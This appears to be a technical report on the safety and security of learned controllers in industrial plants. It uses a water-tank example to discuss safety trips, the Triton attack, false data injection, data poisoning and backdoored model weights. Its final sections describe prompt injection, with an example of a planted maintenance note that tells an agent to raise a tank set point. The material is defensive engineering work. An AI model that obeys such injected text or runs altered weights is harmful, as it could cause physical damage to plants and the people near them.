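Multiplying the chances is correct only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several layers at once, and even a rare one can account for most of the combined risk. Suppose that in 1 in 100 control failures at the tank, the same cause also disables the trip. The trip's chance of failing when control has failed then rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, and the tank overflows 0.00015 times a year. This misses the target, although every component is as reliable as before. To meet the target, a shared cause can disable the trip in at most about 1 in 200 control failures.

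Clause 9.4 of IEC 61511 requires an assessment of these common causes, which may use judgement or calculation. The assessment must consider the causes themselves and the independence, diversity and physical separation of the layers. Two sensors on separate pipe connections are independent in one sense, but Marszal notes that both connections can clog at the same time because they hold the same fluid. The table below applies the assessment to the tank.

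| Shared item | How one cause could defeat control and trip | Separation at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt clogs both connections | Connections at different points and two ways of measuring level |
| Logic | A processor fault stops both functions | A separate logic solver for the trip |
| Valves | Debris holds the only inlet valve open | A second inlet valve that only the trip operates |
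| Power | A power cut leaves the inlet open and disables the trip | A second valve that a spring closes when power fails |
| Networks | An attacker on the control network reaches the trip | A separate safety network that only sends data out |
| Engineering workstations | Malware on one laptop changes both programs | A laptop that connects only to the safety network |
| Staff | One technician miscalibrates both level sensors in the same way | Different technicians for the two sensors |

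A backup processor in the ordinary control system does not count as separate logic. Marszal explains that it takes over only after the system detects a fault in the main processor, so an undetected fault never triggers the switch. The two processors also share parts and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. In a safety controller, by contrast, several processors do all the work in parallel and compare their results.

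The spring in the second valve makes the trip depend less on other equipment. HSE distinguishes passive actions, such as removing power, from active ones that need a supply to keep working. If a trip must inject a chemical or run an emergency pump, its power supply becomes part of the safety system and has to be correspondingly reliable.

The tank's zones also need to change, because one maintenance laptop serves the PLC, the learned controller and the trip. Malware on it could alter all three over a few visits, so the trip needs its own laptop.

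### The Triton attack

In June and August 2017, attackers who had reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia caused two shutdowns. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, was written for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers and was the first publicly known to target safety systems.

The safety system was not isolated enough from the rest of the plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) concludes that the owner had not properly segmented the safety network. The security company FireEye, in a report quoted by CircleID (2017), found that the attackers had gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August outage, says in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the plant was secure on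 paper but had a poorly configured boundary between its office and plant networks.

The physical key switch on Triconex controllers could still have made the attack much harder, because its "Run" position blocks program changes. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the switch had been in "Program" while the plant was running. It also concluded that the malware exploited no flaw in the product, but later analysis overturned this. Jeffries and colleagues describe a previously unknown flaw that let the malware modify the controller's firmware. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in June 2018, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), but older versions were still in use when the notice appeared.

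The plant tripped because the attackers made a mistake. Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the output. FireEye found that the controllers began a safe shutdown when the program code failed a validation check between processors. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a US indictment alleges that the malware was meant to stop the safety systems from working while they appeared normal, though no court has tested that allegation.

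The shutdown is good evidence for designing safety controllers to fail safe, since a mismatch stopped the plant instead of leaving it unprotected, but it does little to show that such controllers can withstand an attack. Voting between the three processors protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a harmful program that all three run correctly. Had the malware worked as intended, the plant might have kept running without its last automatic protection. Gutmanis says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

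The staff also missed a warning when the June outage affected one controller, because investigators looked for mechanical and engineering faults but not for an attacker. Schneider Electric told Dark Reading that the controller's memory was cleared when the plant disconnected it, so the company could not have identified an attack from the parts it received. The attackers remained in the network, and in August six controllers failed. Each outage lasted about a week. Phil Neray, another security specialist in the same article, blames the fact that neither the office IT team nor the plant's engineers were clearly responsible for checking that the security measures worked.

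Despite this risk, owners have reasons to connect the two systems. Dragos notes that sharing a network saves wiring and support costs and lets operators see safety data on their usual screens. One middle option is a firewall that lets the control network read from the safety controllers but not program them, with the engineering workstation on the safety controllers' side. The FBI recommends an isolated safety network, a one-way gateway for outgoing data, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch is set to "Program".

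Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protections that are harder to reach through a network, including relief valves, dikes and safety logic built from relays (electrically operated switches). At the tank, a float could open a relay and cut power to the supply pump. The relay contains no program, so an attacker could not reprogram it remotely.

### What this means for a learned controller

The trip activates when the level reaches 3.9 m, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a hijacked computer or a mistake in the learned weights. An engineer can calculate the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) without understanding the controller. Engineers can therefore rely on the trip without trusting the controller, provided that the two share nothing and that the controller causes no more demands on the trip than the calculation assumes.

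The first condition is easy to break by accident when a controller learns from data, because its developers may want every available measurement as an input, including the level from the trip's own sensor. A data diode could deliver that reading without letting any command travel back to the trip. But if the sensor sticks at 2 m, which we suppose happens once in 50 years, a controller that relies on it overfills the tank and the trip does not activate. Only the alarm can then prevent an overflow, so the tank overflows 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year from this cause alone, 20 times the target. The diode stops an attack on the trip but does not stop both systems from failing when the shared sensor fails. The learned controller should therefore not use the trip's readings to choose its commands.

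The second condition is harder to check. HSE says that where an ordinary control system can raise the number of demands, designers should take its failure rates and failure modes into account. For a conventional loop, they can draw on experience with similar sensors, valves and controllers. A learned controller adds mistakes in its weights, which are systematic failures and may recur whenever the plant enters the same unfamiliar state. It could run for years without trouble, then fail repeatedly after a change in water use. IEC's lower limit of about 0.09 failures a year restricts what an owner may claim, but it does not show that a particular controller performs that well. IEC also treats more than about one demand a year as a different case, in which the PFD is no longer the right measure, and a controller can raise the number of demands even while staying within all its limits.

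Operating experience reveals an error in the assumed failure rate only slowly. If the true rate is 0.1 control failures a year and failures are independent, the chance of two or more in the first year is about 0.5 per cent, so two failures would be strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low. A year without failures is much weaker evidence that the controller is reliable, because a controller that fails once a year on average, ten times the assumed rate, still has a 37 per cent chance of no failures in its first year.

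## How are learned controllers connected to plants today?

Learned controllers already run cooling equipment, a distillation column in Japan and part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google connected one to its data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report testing a successor with the building-management company Trane at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, supplied the controllers for the column and the gas plant. It announced in 2023 that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had adopted its controller for the column (Yokogawa, 2023), and in October 2025 it announced several more at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

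| | Google data centres | Campus and commercial building | ENEOS column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Thousands of sensors | 50 measurements | Inputs not listed | Inputs not listed |
| Writes | Cooling actions | 12 set points and equipment choices | Two valve openings | Commands to one treatment unit |
| Interval | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Not given | Not given |
| Checks on commands | In the cloud, then on site | In the controller's software, then on site | None described | Existing plant's safety functions |
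| Takes over | On-site rules | On-site rules | Normal operation of the control system | Not given |
| Reported saving | About 30% of cooling energy | 9% and 13% of cooling energy | 40% of steam | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |

All the savings figures come from companies that built or bought the controllers. The public accounts are least detailed for the two process plants, where a wrong command could probably do the most harm.

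### Cooling systems

Google's first system, in 2016, only gave advice. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 Google had let the system act directly.

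Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the data centre's cooling system. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions that would break the operators' constraints or that it has little confidence in, and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre. The local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. This second check is a trust boundary, and it still works if an attacker takes over the cloud software but cannot change the local constraints.

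Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system does so automatically if it violates a constraint. Cooling is then controlled by the on-site rules. Gamble and Gao add that Google deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, which meant giving up some savings. They report that the improvement grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. These figures compare the data centres with their own past performance, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

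*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, several from DeepMind and Google, say their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The label matters little for a trust boundary, because neural networks trained on data choose the actions either way.

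The later system shows in more detail how such a controller picks a command. It first generates up to 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfy 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as the permitted range of a water temperature set point. Ten neural networks, which differ in their random starting weights, then predict the energy use and 24 constrained measurements for each combination. For an upper limit *u*, the software keeps an action only if

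μ + σ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their spread. The more the networks disagree, the further the prediction has to stay from the limit. The software usually picks the remaining action with the best energy score, but in 5 per cent of steps it tries a promising action it is less sure of, in order to learn from the result.

Software can guarantee a limit on a command by checking the command, but a limit on a future measurement holds only if the prediction is right. In early versions of these networks, the predictions did not depend on the actions at all. The old rule-based controller had nearly always taken the same actions, so the networks could predict its records well without learning what the actions did. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one action in the input and checking whether the prediction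 changed as an engineer would expect.

The team also had to correct the constraints. Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits mathematically, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action. Other limits barred the learned controller from actions that the rule-based controller took, and the team relaxed those limits. Each such change moves the trust boundary, so it needs the same review as a change to a PLC program.

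The team also retrained the networks every day. Only the constraints, the on-site checks and the rule-based controller stayed the same from day to day, apart from deliberate changes. Daily retraining would be impractical at the tank, where an engineer brings new weights on a laptop. It would also mean that the evidence from last month's operation concerned a different controller.

The savings from these two sites rest on the best comparison of any in the table. At each site, the learned and rule-based controllers alternated daily for three months. The analysis excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Staff had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. But the tests took place in mild seasons, and the savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For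 Economics* describes the tests as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

### Chemical and gas plants

The ENEOS column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves control the liquid level, which has to stay steady. Conventional automation could not manage the valves well, partly because the outdoor temperature kept changing, so operators set them by hand.

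Yokogawa introduced its controller in three steps. The learning algorithm was first trained on a simulator. The controller then proposed valve settings, which operators typed into the control system. Finally, the controller moved the valves itself, for 35 days in January and February 2022 and, after a maintenance shutdown, for the rest of a field test that lasted almost a year. Yokogawa reports that no problems occurred and that steam use fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control.

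Yokogawa's two accounts disagree about whether the same model ran all year. The 2023 announcement says it stayed in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown, which the company presents as evidence of robustness. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later customer story, says that a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If both accounts mean the same shutdown, the test covered at least two versions of the controller.

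In the customer story, plant staff say they had no worries because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. They also say they had tried and failed to automate these valves with the ordinary control system, so returning to normal seems to mean that operators take over the valves again. The column suited a learned controller because nothing else could automate it, which also means it has no automatic fallback of comparable quality.

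At Fadhili, learned controllers run the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solution to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* describes several coordinated controllers, which it calls agents. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and then introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit after another, until they controlled the core process. It connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply.

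Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the interlocks, which automatically block unsafe combinations of actions, remained intact. Neither account specifies where these functions run, which matters because a protection in the ordinary control system is credited with much less risk reduction than a separate safety system.

The savings at Fadhili are initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* gives the same figures from the same announcement, so the three reports count as one source. Engineer Live also credits the agents with the robustness that critical energy applications require. In its own definition, Yokogawa claims only that such AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

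### Newer work in power and water

Learned control of power grids is still mostly a research subject. *RL2Grid* (2025) introduces simulated control tasks, designed with grid operators, and finds that existing methods struggle with the physical limits of real grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also identifies the gap between test cases and real networks as a significant challenge.

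*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a smaller live trial that gives an idea of how wide that gap can be. The paper compares a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, then over three days on real equipment.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
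| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (per cent) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The learned controller did better on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in reality, even though the team had calibrated the simulator. Three days are too few to settle which controller is better on cost, but the deviation in supply more than tripled, which is harder to dismiss. The result is also relevant to both Yokogawa installations, whose controllers learned on simulators. It supports the middle step at ENEOS, in which operators entered the controller's proposals before it got access to the valves.

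In water treatment, the most recent work ranges from advice for operators to plans for direct control. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a learned simulator that lets an operator compare two aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours, but the operator still chooses the plan. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) describes learned control of chlorine in drinking-water networks, tested only in simulation because, the company argues, nobody can experiment on a live network. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* reports plans for a full-scale test of learned disinfection control for wastewater, as part of a Water Research Foundation project.

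Suppliers are already selling such systems. *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, a 2026 announcement carried by Water Online, describes a product that keeps learning while it works alongside a plant's existing controls. The efficiency gains it reports are the supplier's own claims. An owner would have to decide which checks remain valid after the controller changes, as with the daily retraining of the cooling systems.

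### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA's voluntary guidance on AI in OT, published five weeks after the Fadhili announcement, is more cautious than the practice at either process plant. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response, but it does not specify how much is acceptable. Its table of AI uses by Purdue level has no example of a learned controller that continuously drives valves, like the one at ENEOS.

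The same table lists maintaining a known safe state as a use for small predictive models in local controllers, so the guidance is less strict on safety than its warning about language models suggests. An owner could read this as permission to put a learned model into a protective function, but the reasons for keeping the tank's trip separate from the learned controller would still apply.

CISA also asks owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control, for example a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI. The tank's owner might let the PLC take over in three cases: the level passes 3.6 m, no command arrives for three seconds, or the level stays more than 0.3 m from its target for ten minutes. The third case covers a controller that performs badly without causing immediate danger. Whether 3.6 m leaves enough time depends on how fast the tank can fill and how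 fast the valve can close, which is discussed under runtime monitors.

Reverting also has to be possible in practice. CISA tells owners to write ways of bypassing or replacing the AI into their safety and incident procedures, and to get from suppliers a way to switch AI features off. The log should record the AI's commands under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

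The guidance also advises operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, so that people can validate the output. But it does not settle whether explainability tools are good enough for OT, so an owner should not yet count an explanation as a check on a command.

### When can a person approve a command?

Approval protects a plant only if someone can judge the command before it does harm, and in plasma control nobody can. Chip.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (2026) describes a fusion experiment in which a learned controller from Princeton made a decision every 20 milliseconds, detected one instability about 200 milliseconds in advance, and prevented it. The wastewater operator who compares two aeration plans, by contrast, has hours to think.

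The tank lies between the two. If its learned controller sent a valve opening only every five minutes, as the cooling systems do, it would send 288 commands a day. At a minute each, judging them would take a fifth of an operator's time for a single valve, the kind of burden Google's operators complained about. Five minutes is also too long between commands for the tank, because a fully open inlet raises the level by 1.5 m in that time if the outlet is shut. An operator might reasonably approve a full opening at 2.5 m, and the water would be at the rim when the next command was due unless something else intervened.

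Approval works better for set points. If the learned controller proposes a new level once per shift and a PID loop holds it, the operator has time to question a proposal of 3.7 m while the loop handles changes in the outlet flow.

The operator also needs information that does not come from the controller's inputs. If the level sensor sticks at 2 m, the operator sees the same false reading as the controller and approves the opening. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The tank operators' screen also shows the reading from the trip's sensor, so they can compare the two in seconds.

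Even with time and good data, the operator may not be able to tell a clever command from a bad one. During the first 35 days at ENEOS, the controller moved the valves in ways that operators had not thought of, and several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. Yokogawa reports that they are now comfortable with it, though they may understand it better or may only be used to it. The plant gains little from the controller if operators reject every command they would not have chosen, but their approval is a weak check if they accept commands they cannot explain. Fixed limits on the command avoid this problem because nobody has to understand the controller to enforce them.

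The phone calls also suggest that a stop button is not enough if operators doubt their authority to use it. Written procedures should let them stop the controller before explaining why.

Some practitioners would grant autonomy according to how easily a mistake can be undone. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, quotes Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania, who says AI should make changes alone only if it can reverse its wrong decisions. He knows of no operational technology (OT) site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. His comments concern network management, where staff can often restore the old settings. Physical effects cannot always be undone this way, since returning a valve to its old position does not recover water that has already overflowed.

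### Keeping the fallback ready

CISA accepts either conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. Both cooling systems fall back on rules that could already run the whole plant. In the tests that Luo and colleagues describe, those rules also ran the plant every other day. The alternation was meant to measure savings, but it would also have soon exposed any fault in the fallback.

The better the learned controller works, the less operators practice manual control. CISA's warning about fading manual skills describes a risk, not a measured effect. Operators may also have to take over when the plant is harder to run than usual. The cooling controller, for example, gave up control when it had violated a constraint by too much or could find no permitted action.

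If the operator's skills fade and they fail to act on the alarm 1 time in 5, instead of the assumed 1 in 10, the overflow rate becomes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0001 a year. That only just meets the tank's target of one overflow in 10,000 years. Stopping a pump is easy to rehearse, but holding the level by hand for a whole shift takes more practice. The owner could schedule one manual shift a month, with the learned controller switched off.

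A PID loop in the PLC would be a better fallback for the tank, because its performance does not decline with disuse and it can take over within a second. The ENEOS column apparently had no such option. Regular manual operation there would use some of the steam that the learned controller saves, but without that practice the plant would depend more each year on a controller that its operators could no longer replace.

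## How can untrusted inputs reach a learned controller, and what limits the damage?

A learned controller's commands depend on live measurements, its training data and the file that holds its weights. Some controllers also use forecasts from outside the plant, and language-model agents read text. An attacker who can alter any of these inputs can change the commands without breaking into the controller or the PLC, and ordinary faults can have the same effect.

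### Live measurements

Large plants and networks often have more meters than they need, so a computer can check whether the readings agree. A power grid's control centre uses a calculation called state estimation to find the grid state that best fits its readings, then looks for readings that do not fit. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that false readings can pass this check.

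In the linear version of the calculation, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* of the grid through

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where the matrix *H* describes the grid's layout and *e* is measurement error. The computer finds the best-fitting estimate *x̂* and then the mismatch ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which is the overall distance between the actual readings and those that *x̂* predicts. It reports bad data if the mismatch exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

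Suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error in the state. The added part fits the grid's layout perfectly, so the best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new mismatch is

‖*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖.

The mismatch has not changed, however large *c* is. The calculation only compares the readings with each other, and they still agree.

For example, two identical power lines each carry *x* megawatts and join to feed a third, which carries 2*x*. Each line has an equally accurate meter, and the computer raises an alarm if the mismatch exceeds 1.

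| Case | Readings | Best estimate of *x* | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker alters the first meter | 12, 10, 20 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Attacker alters all three meters to fit | 12, 12, 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Third meter is out of the attacker's reach | 12, 12, 20 | 10.7 | 2.3 |

To make a large change without being detected, the attacker must alter all three meters. If the third is out of reach, the check detects the mismatch. Small changes can still get through because the check has to tolerate some measurement error. For example, raising the first two readings by 0.8 gives a mismatch of about 0.9, just below the threshold, but moves the estimate by less than 0.3.

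An attacker doesn't need to control most of a grid's meters. In a simulated test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen variable.

The attack is still difficult. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that many meters are in guarded places. The linear model also becomes less accurate on large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. A learned controller that acts directly on the estimate would remove the operators' check, because its commands would take effect before anyone had looked at the numbers.

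According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013), an attacker cannot introduce an undetectable error into a variable if the protected meters alone are enough to determine it. In the example, protecting the third meter is enough to secure *x*, because *x* is half its reading. An owner therefore does not have to protect every meter, and can start with enough of them to determine the variables that matter most for safety.

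At the tank, that variable is the level, and the consistency check is a water balance, in which the floor area times the rate at which the level rises must equal inflow minus outflow. Suppose the true level is 2 m, the inlet is fully open and 0.02 cubic metres a second are leaving. The level should rise by 3 mm a second. If an attacker freezes the level reading at 2 m, the check soon fails. If the attacker also raises the outflow reading to 0.05, matching the inflow, the false readings pass the check, and the controller keeps the valve open because the tank seems to be emptying as fast as it fills. The true level reaches the trip's threshold of 3.9 m after about ten and a half minutes.

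The balance also misses slow changes. If the outflow meter may be wrong by 2 per cent and the flow is 0.04 cubic metres a second, the expected level can drift from the true one by almost 30 cm an hour without any attack. An attacker who shifts the level reading more slowly than that can go undetected because the change could be normal meter error.

A second level reading from another zone solves both problems. The trip's own sensor already reports to the operators' screen, so a small program there can compare the two levels and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 10 cm. In the fast attack, the alarm sounds after about 33 seconds and leaves the operator ten minutes to respond. The trip's reading never reaches the learned controller, so the trip and the controller do not depend on the same sensor. If the attacker also controls the screen, the alarm fails but the trip still works.

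CISA also advises owners to include adversarial inputs in their threat models. These are small changes to a network's inputs, chosen to change its output a great deal. If a proportional controller moves the valve by 50 percentage points per metre of error, a level reading that is wrong by 1 cm moves it by only half a point. A neural network has no such fixed ratio, so it may barely react to 1 cm at one level and swing the valve from nearly shut to nearly open at another. Engineers have to measure or calculate its response to find out where this happens. A limit in the PLC on how fast the valve may move reduces the effect of a brief disturbance, but not of one that lasts.

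### Training records

If the training records are wrong, the controller can learn the wrong rule and apply it long after the readings are correct again. CISA warns of both intentional and inadvertent data poisoning, the corruption of data a model learns from. A level sensor that sticks for a week causes inadvertent poisoning if nobody removes that week's readings from the archive.

An attacker may need to alter only a small share of the training data. One reading a second gives about 31.5 million records a year. If the tank level is above 3.6 m for 0.1 per cent of the time, only about 31,500 of those records cover a nearly full tank. Altering just those could change what the controller learns about the most dangerous states while barely affecting its average error over the whole archive. CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data. This scarcity also helps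 the attacker, because few true records contradict the false ones.

The guidance tells owners to know where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control, and manage who can view or change it. They should also find out how AI suppliers access the data, particularly from abroad or through the cloud. Plant data should be kept secret too, because an attacker who obtains a central archive of it can plan a more precise attack. The false outflow reading at the tank, for example, works only if the attacker knows how the tank normally behaves.

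Frequent retraining gives false data more chances to enter a model, but CISA recommends updating models continuously with new plant data to improve their precision. With daily retraining, as in the cooling systems that Google and Trane tested, one day's false readings can influence the next day's controller. The owner may then repair the sensor and believe the incident is over, although the controller has already learned from the false readings.

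One control is to store each record in a form that nobody can change, on a computer that the analysts can read but not write to. This protects records only after they arrive, so a reading that was false on arrival stays false. The new controller therefore needs tests that do not come from the archive. For example, an engineer can calculate from the tank's size that the inlet should be almost shut at 3.7 m when the outlet is closed, and require every new version to do this.

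At the tank, the engineer can also test the controller across the whole range of inputs after each update. Steps of 1 cm in level, 0.001 cubic metres a second in outflow and 1 per cent in valve position give just over two million combinations. This test works only if the controller has no memory of earlier readings, and it can miss odd behaviour between steps.

### Model files and updates

Altering the weights gives an attacker the most direct control over a learned controller's behaviour. The altered controller can issue the same commands as before except under one rare combination of readings, which the attacker can wait for or create. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to include that combination.

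The file can also be dangerous before the controller issues any command, because some common formats for storing neural networks can run code when loaded. The tank's owner should accept only a format that holds nothing but numbers and a description of the layers, and should load the file on a test computer first.

A signature gives no protection if an attacker altered the weights before the supplier signed them. CISA advises owners to require a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product) and to ask where the product's AI models come from and where they run. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and a supplier could change the model over that connection without anyone carrying a file into the plant. Owners should therefore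 ask whether the AI can run on site without an internet connection.

CISA recommends testing an AI system on separate equipment before moving it into production. At the tank, the new version could then run alongside the old one for a few weeks, with its commands going to a log instead of the PLC. Engineers would examine every large difference between the two versions' commands, and would keep the old file so they could restore it within minutes.

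### Forecasts from outside

A waterworks may want to fill its tank before the morning peak, so its controller needs a forecast of water use. A false forecast might lead the controller to hold the level at 3.7 m while the outlet is shut. This breaks no limit, but if the inlet then opened fully, the level would pass 3.8 m in 20 seconds, compared with 160 seconds from 3.0 m.

A forecast is harder to check than a measurement because the owner cannot compare it with sensor readings until the time it refers to. Before then, the owner can compare it with the same hour in earlier weeks or with a second supplier's forecast, and can stop using a source whose past forecasts were poor. But an unusual forecast may be right, for example on the day of a large fire, so rejecting all unusual forecasts would make forecasting much less useful.

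Limiting what the forecast can affect is more dependable. If the neural network receives the forecast directly, a limit on the forecast's value does not show how strongly the network will react. A simple rule outside the network could instead turn the forecast into a target level between 2.5 and 3.3 m. Even a completely false forecast could then raise the target only to 3.3 m, and a fully open inlet would need 100 seconds to raise the level from there to 3.8 m.

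The forecast also needs its own conduit. The plant can collect it from a server in the buffer network, so the supplier never connects to the plant. If many waterworks or power plants buy the same forecast, one false value could change how all of them operate at once, which no single owner can prevent.

### Biba's integrity rule

Each of these paths ends in the same valve command, and the owner has to decide how far the PLC may rely on it. Biba's integrity rule, from 1970s military computing, can help with this decision. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level based on how much harm an improper change could do. Integrity is separate from secrecy, since a false water level can make the tank overflow even though the level is hardly secret.

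In the version of the rule that suits a learned controller best, a program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level of the program = min(its old level, level of the data).

A program may change only data at or below its own integrity level. Together, these two conditions prevent information from gaining integrity as it passes through a chain of programs.

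The table applies the rule to the tank, with three illustrative levels.

| What the controller depends on | How it could go wrong | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Level, outflow and valve position | A sensor fault or an attacker in the control zone | Medium |
| Training records | Malware in the office, or old sensor faults | Low |
| Weights | The training computer or a supplier's file | Low |
| Forecast of water use | An outside company or its network | Low |

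The valve command therefore has low integrity. Removing the forecast would not raise it, because the learned controller's weights come from a computer in the office. The office has a target security level of 2 and the controller's zone has a target of 3, so an attacker who can defeat only the office's protection can still influence the controller through its weights. The owner could train the controller in a separate zone with a target of 3, but the training records would still come from an archive in a zone with a target of 2.

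The rule deals with improper changes from outside a program. It leaves flaws inside the program to verification, in which engineers prove or carefully check that the program does what it should. Most neural networks have not been verified this way, so a learned controller's output should count as low-integrity even if all its inputs are sound.

The owner cannot avoid this result by choosing either of the other two versions of the rule. One forbids a program to read anything below its own level, which would keep the controller's level high but deprive it of most of its data. The other lets a program read anything without losing its level, but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An engineer can write such checks into a PLC program, but nobody can assume that a neural network has learned them.

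If the PLC obeyed the command unchecked, its own integrity level would fall too, and soon everything in the control zone would have the lowest level. Some component has to check the command before the PLC acts on it. Biba's rule forbids such a component, because it turns low-integrity data into a high-integrity command. Engineers must justify this exception separately, so the component should be small enough to verify completely and should contain nothing that the learned controller or its developers can change.

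The PLC's cut-off at 3.85 m is such a check, since it closes the inlet whatever command arrives. But it uses the same level reading as the controller, so it fails if that reading is false. A runtime monitor has the same weakness if it shares the controller's sensors. The trip has its own sensor and reads nothing from the controller or the PLC, so false data on either cannot lower its integrity. The operators' screen can still show the trip's status, because the rule lets less trusted equipment read from more trusted equipment.

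### Text that becomes an instruction

A language-model agent adds another path, because it can take an instruction from any text it reads. The operator's request, a maintenance note and a supplier's manual all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in text the agent will read as part of its work. CISA names prompt injection as a risk specific to AI systems.

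Suppose an agent at the tank reads the maintenance notes every morning and can change the level set point. Someone who can write in the notes but has no access to the plant adds a sentence that tells the agent to raise the set point to 3.75 m. The firewall lets the note through because the agent is supposed to read it. Even without an attacker, the agent may mistake an old instruction for a current order, such as one a contractor left for a colleague before a pump test last year.

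The harm the text can cause depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can only advise, the result is a bad recommendation. If it can load programs into the PLC, as the most powerful version of Kersting and Benndorf's agent can after an engineer confirms, a sentence in a manual could change the plant's logic. The engineer who confirms the change should therefore see the text that prompted it as well as the agent's explanation.

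Filters that search for suspicious phrases help a little, but an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. A stronger control separates reading from acting. One agent, which has no permission to change anything, reads the notes and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the pump's number, one of ten fault types and a date. A second program, which can change the set point, receives only the form. An injected sentence can still make the first agent report a fault that does not exist, but it can't pass a new set point to the second program because the form has no field for one.

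This separation is easy to lose. The form discards information that the second program might have needed, so owners will be tempted to add a field for comments. If the second program is also a language model, an injected instruction can reach it through the comments.

Biba's rule leads to the same design. An agent that has read an outsider's text has low integrity, so its output needs an independent check before it reaches the plant. The fixed checking code at the Korean air-handling plant is one such check. It rejects a forbidden set point regardless of what caused the agent to output it.

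### What an agent can do with access to a PLC

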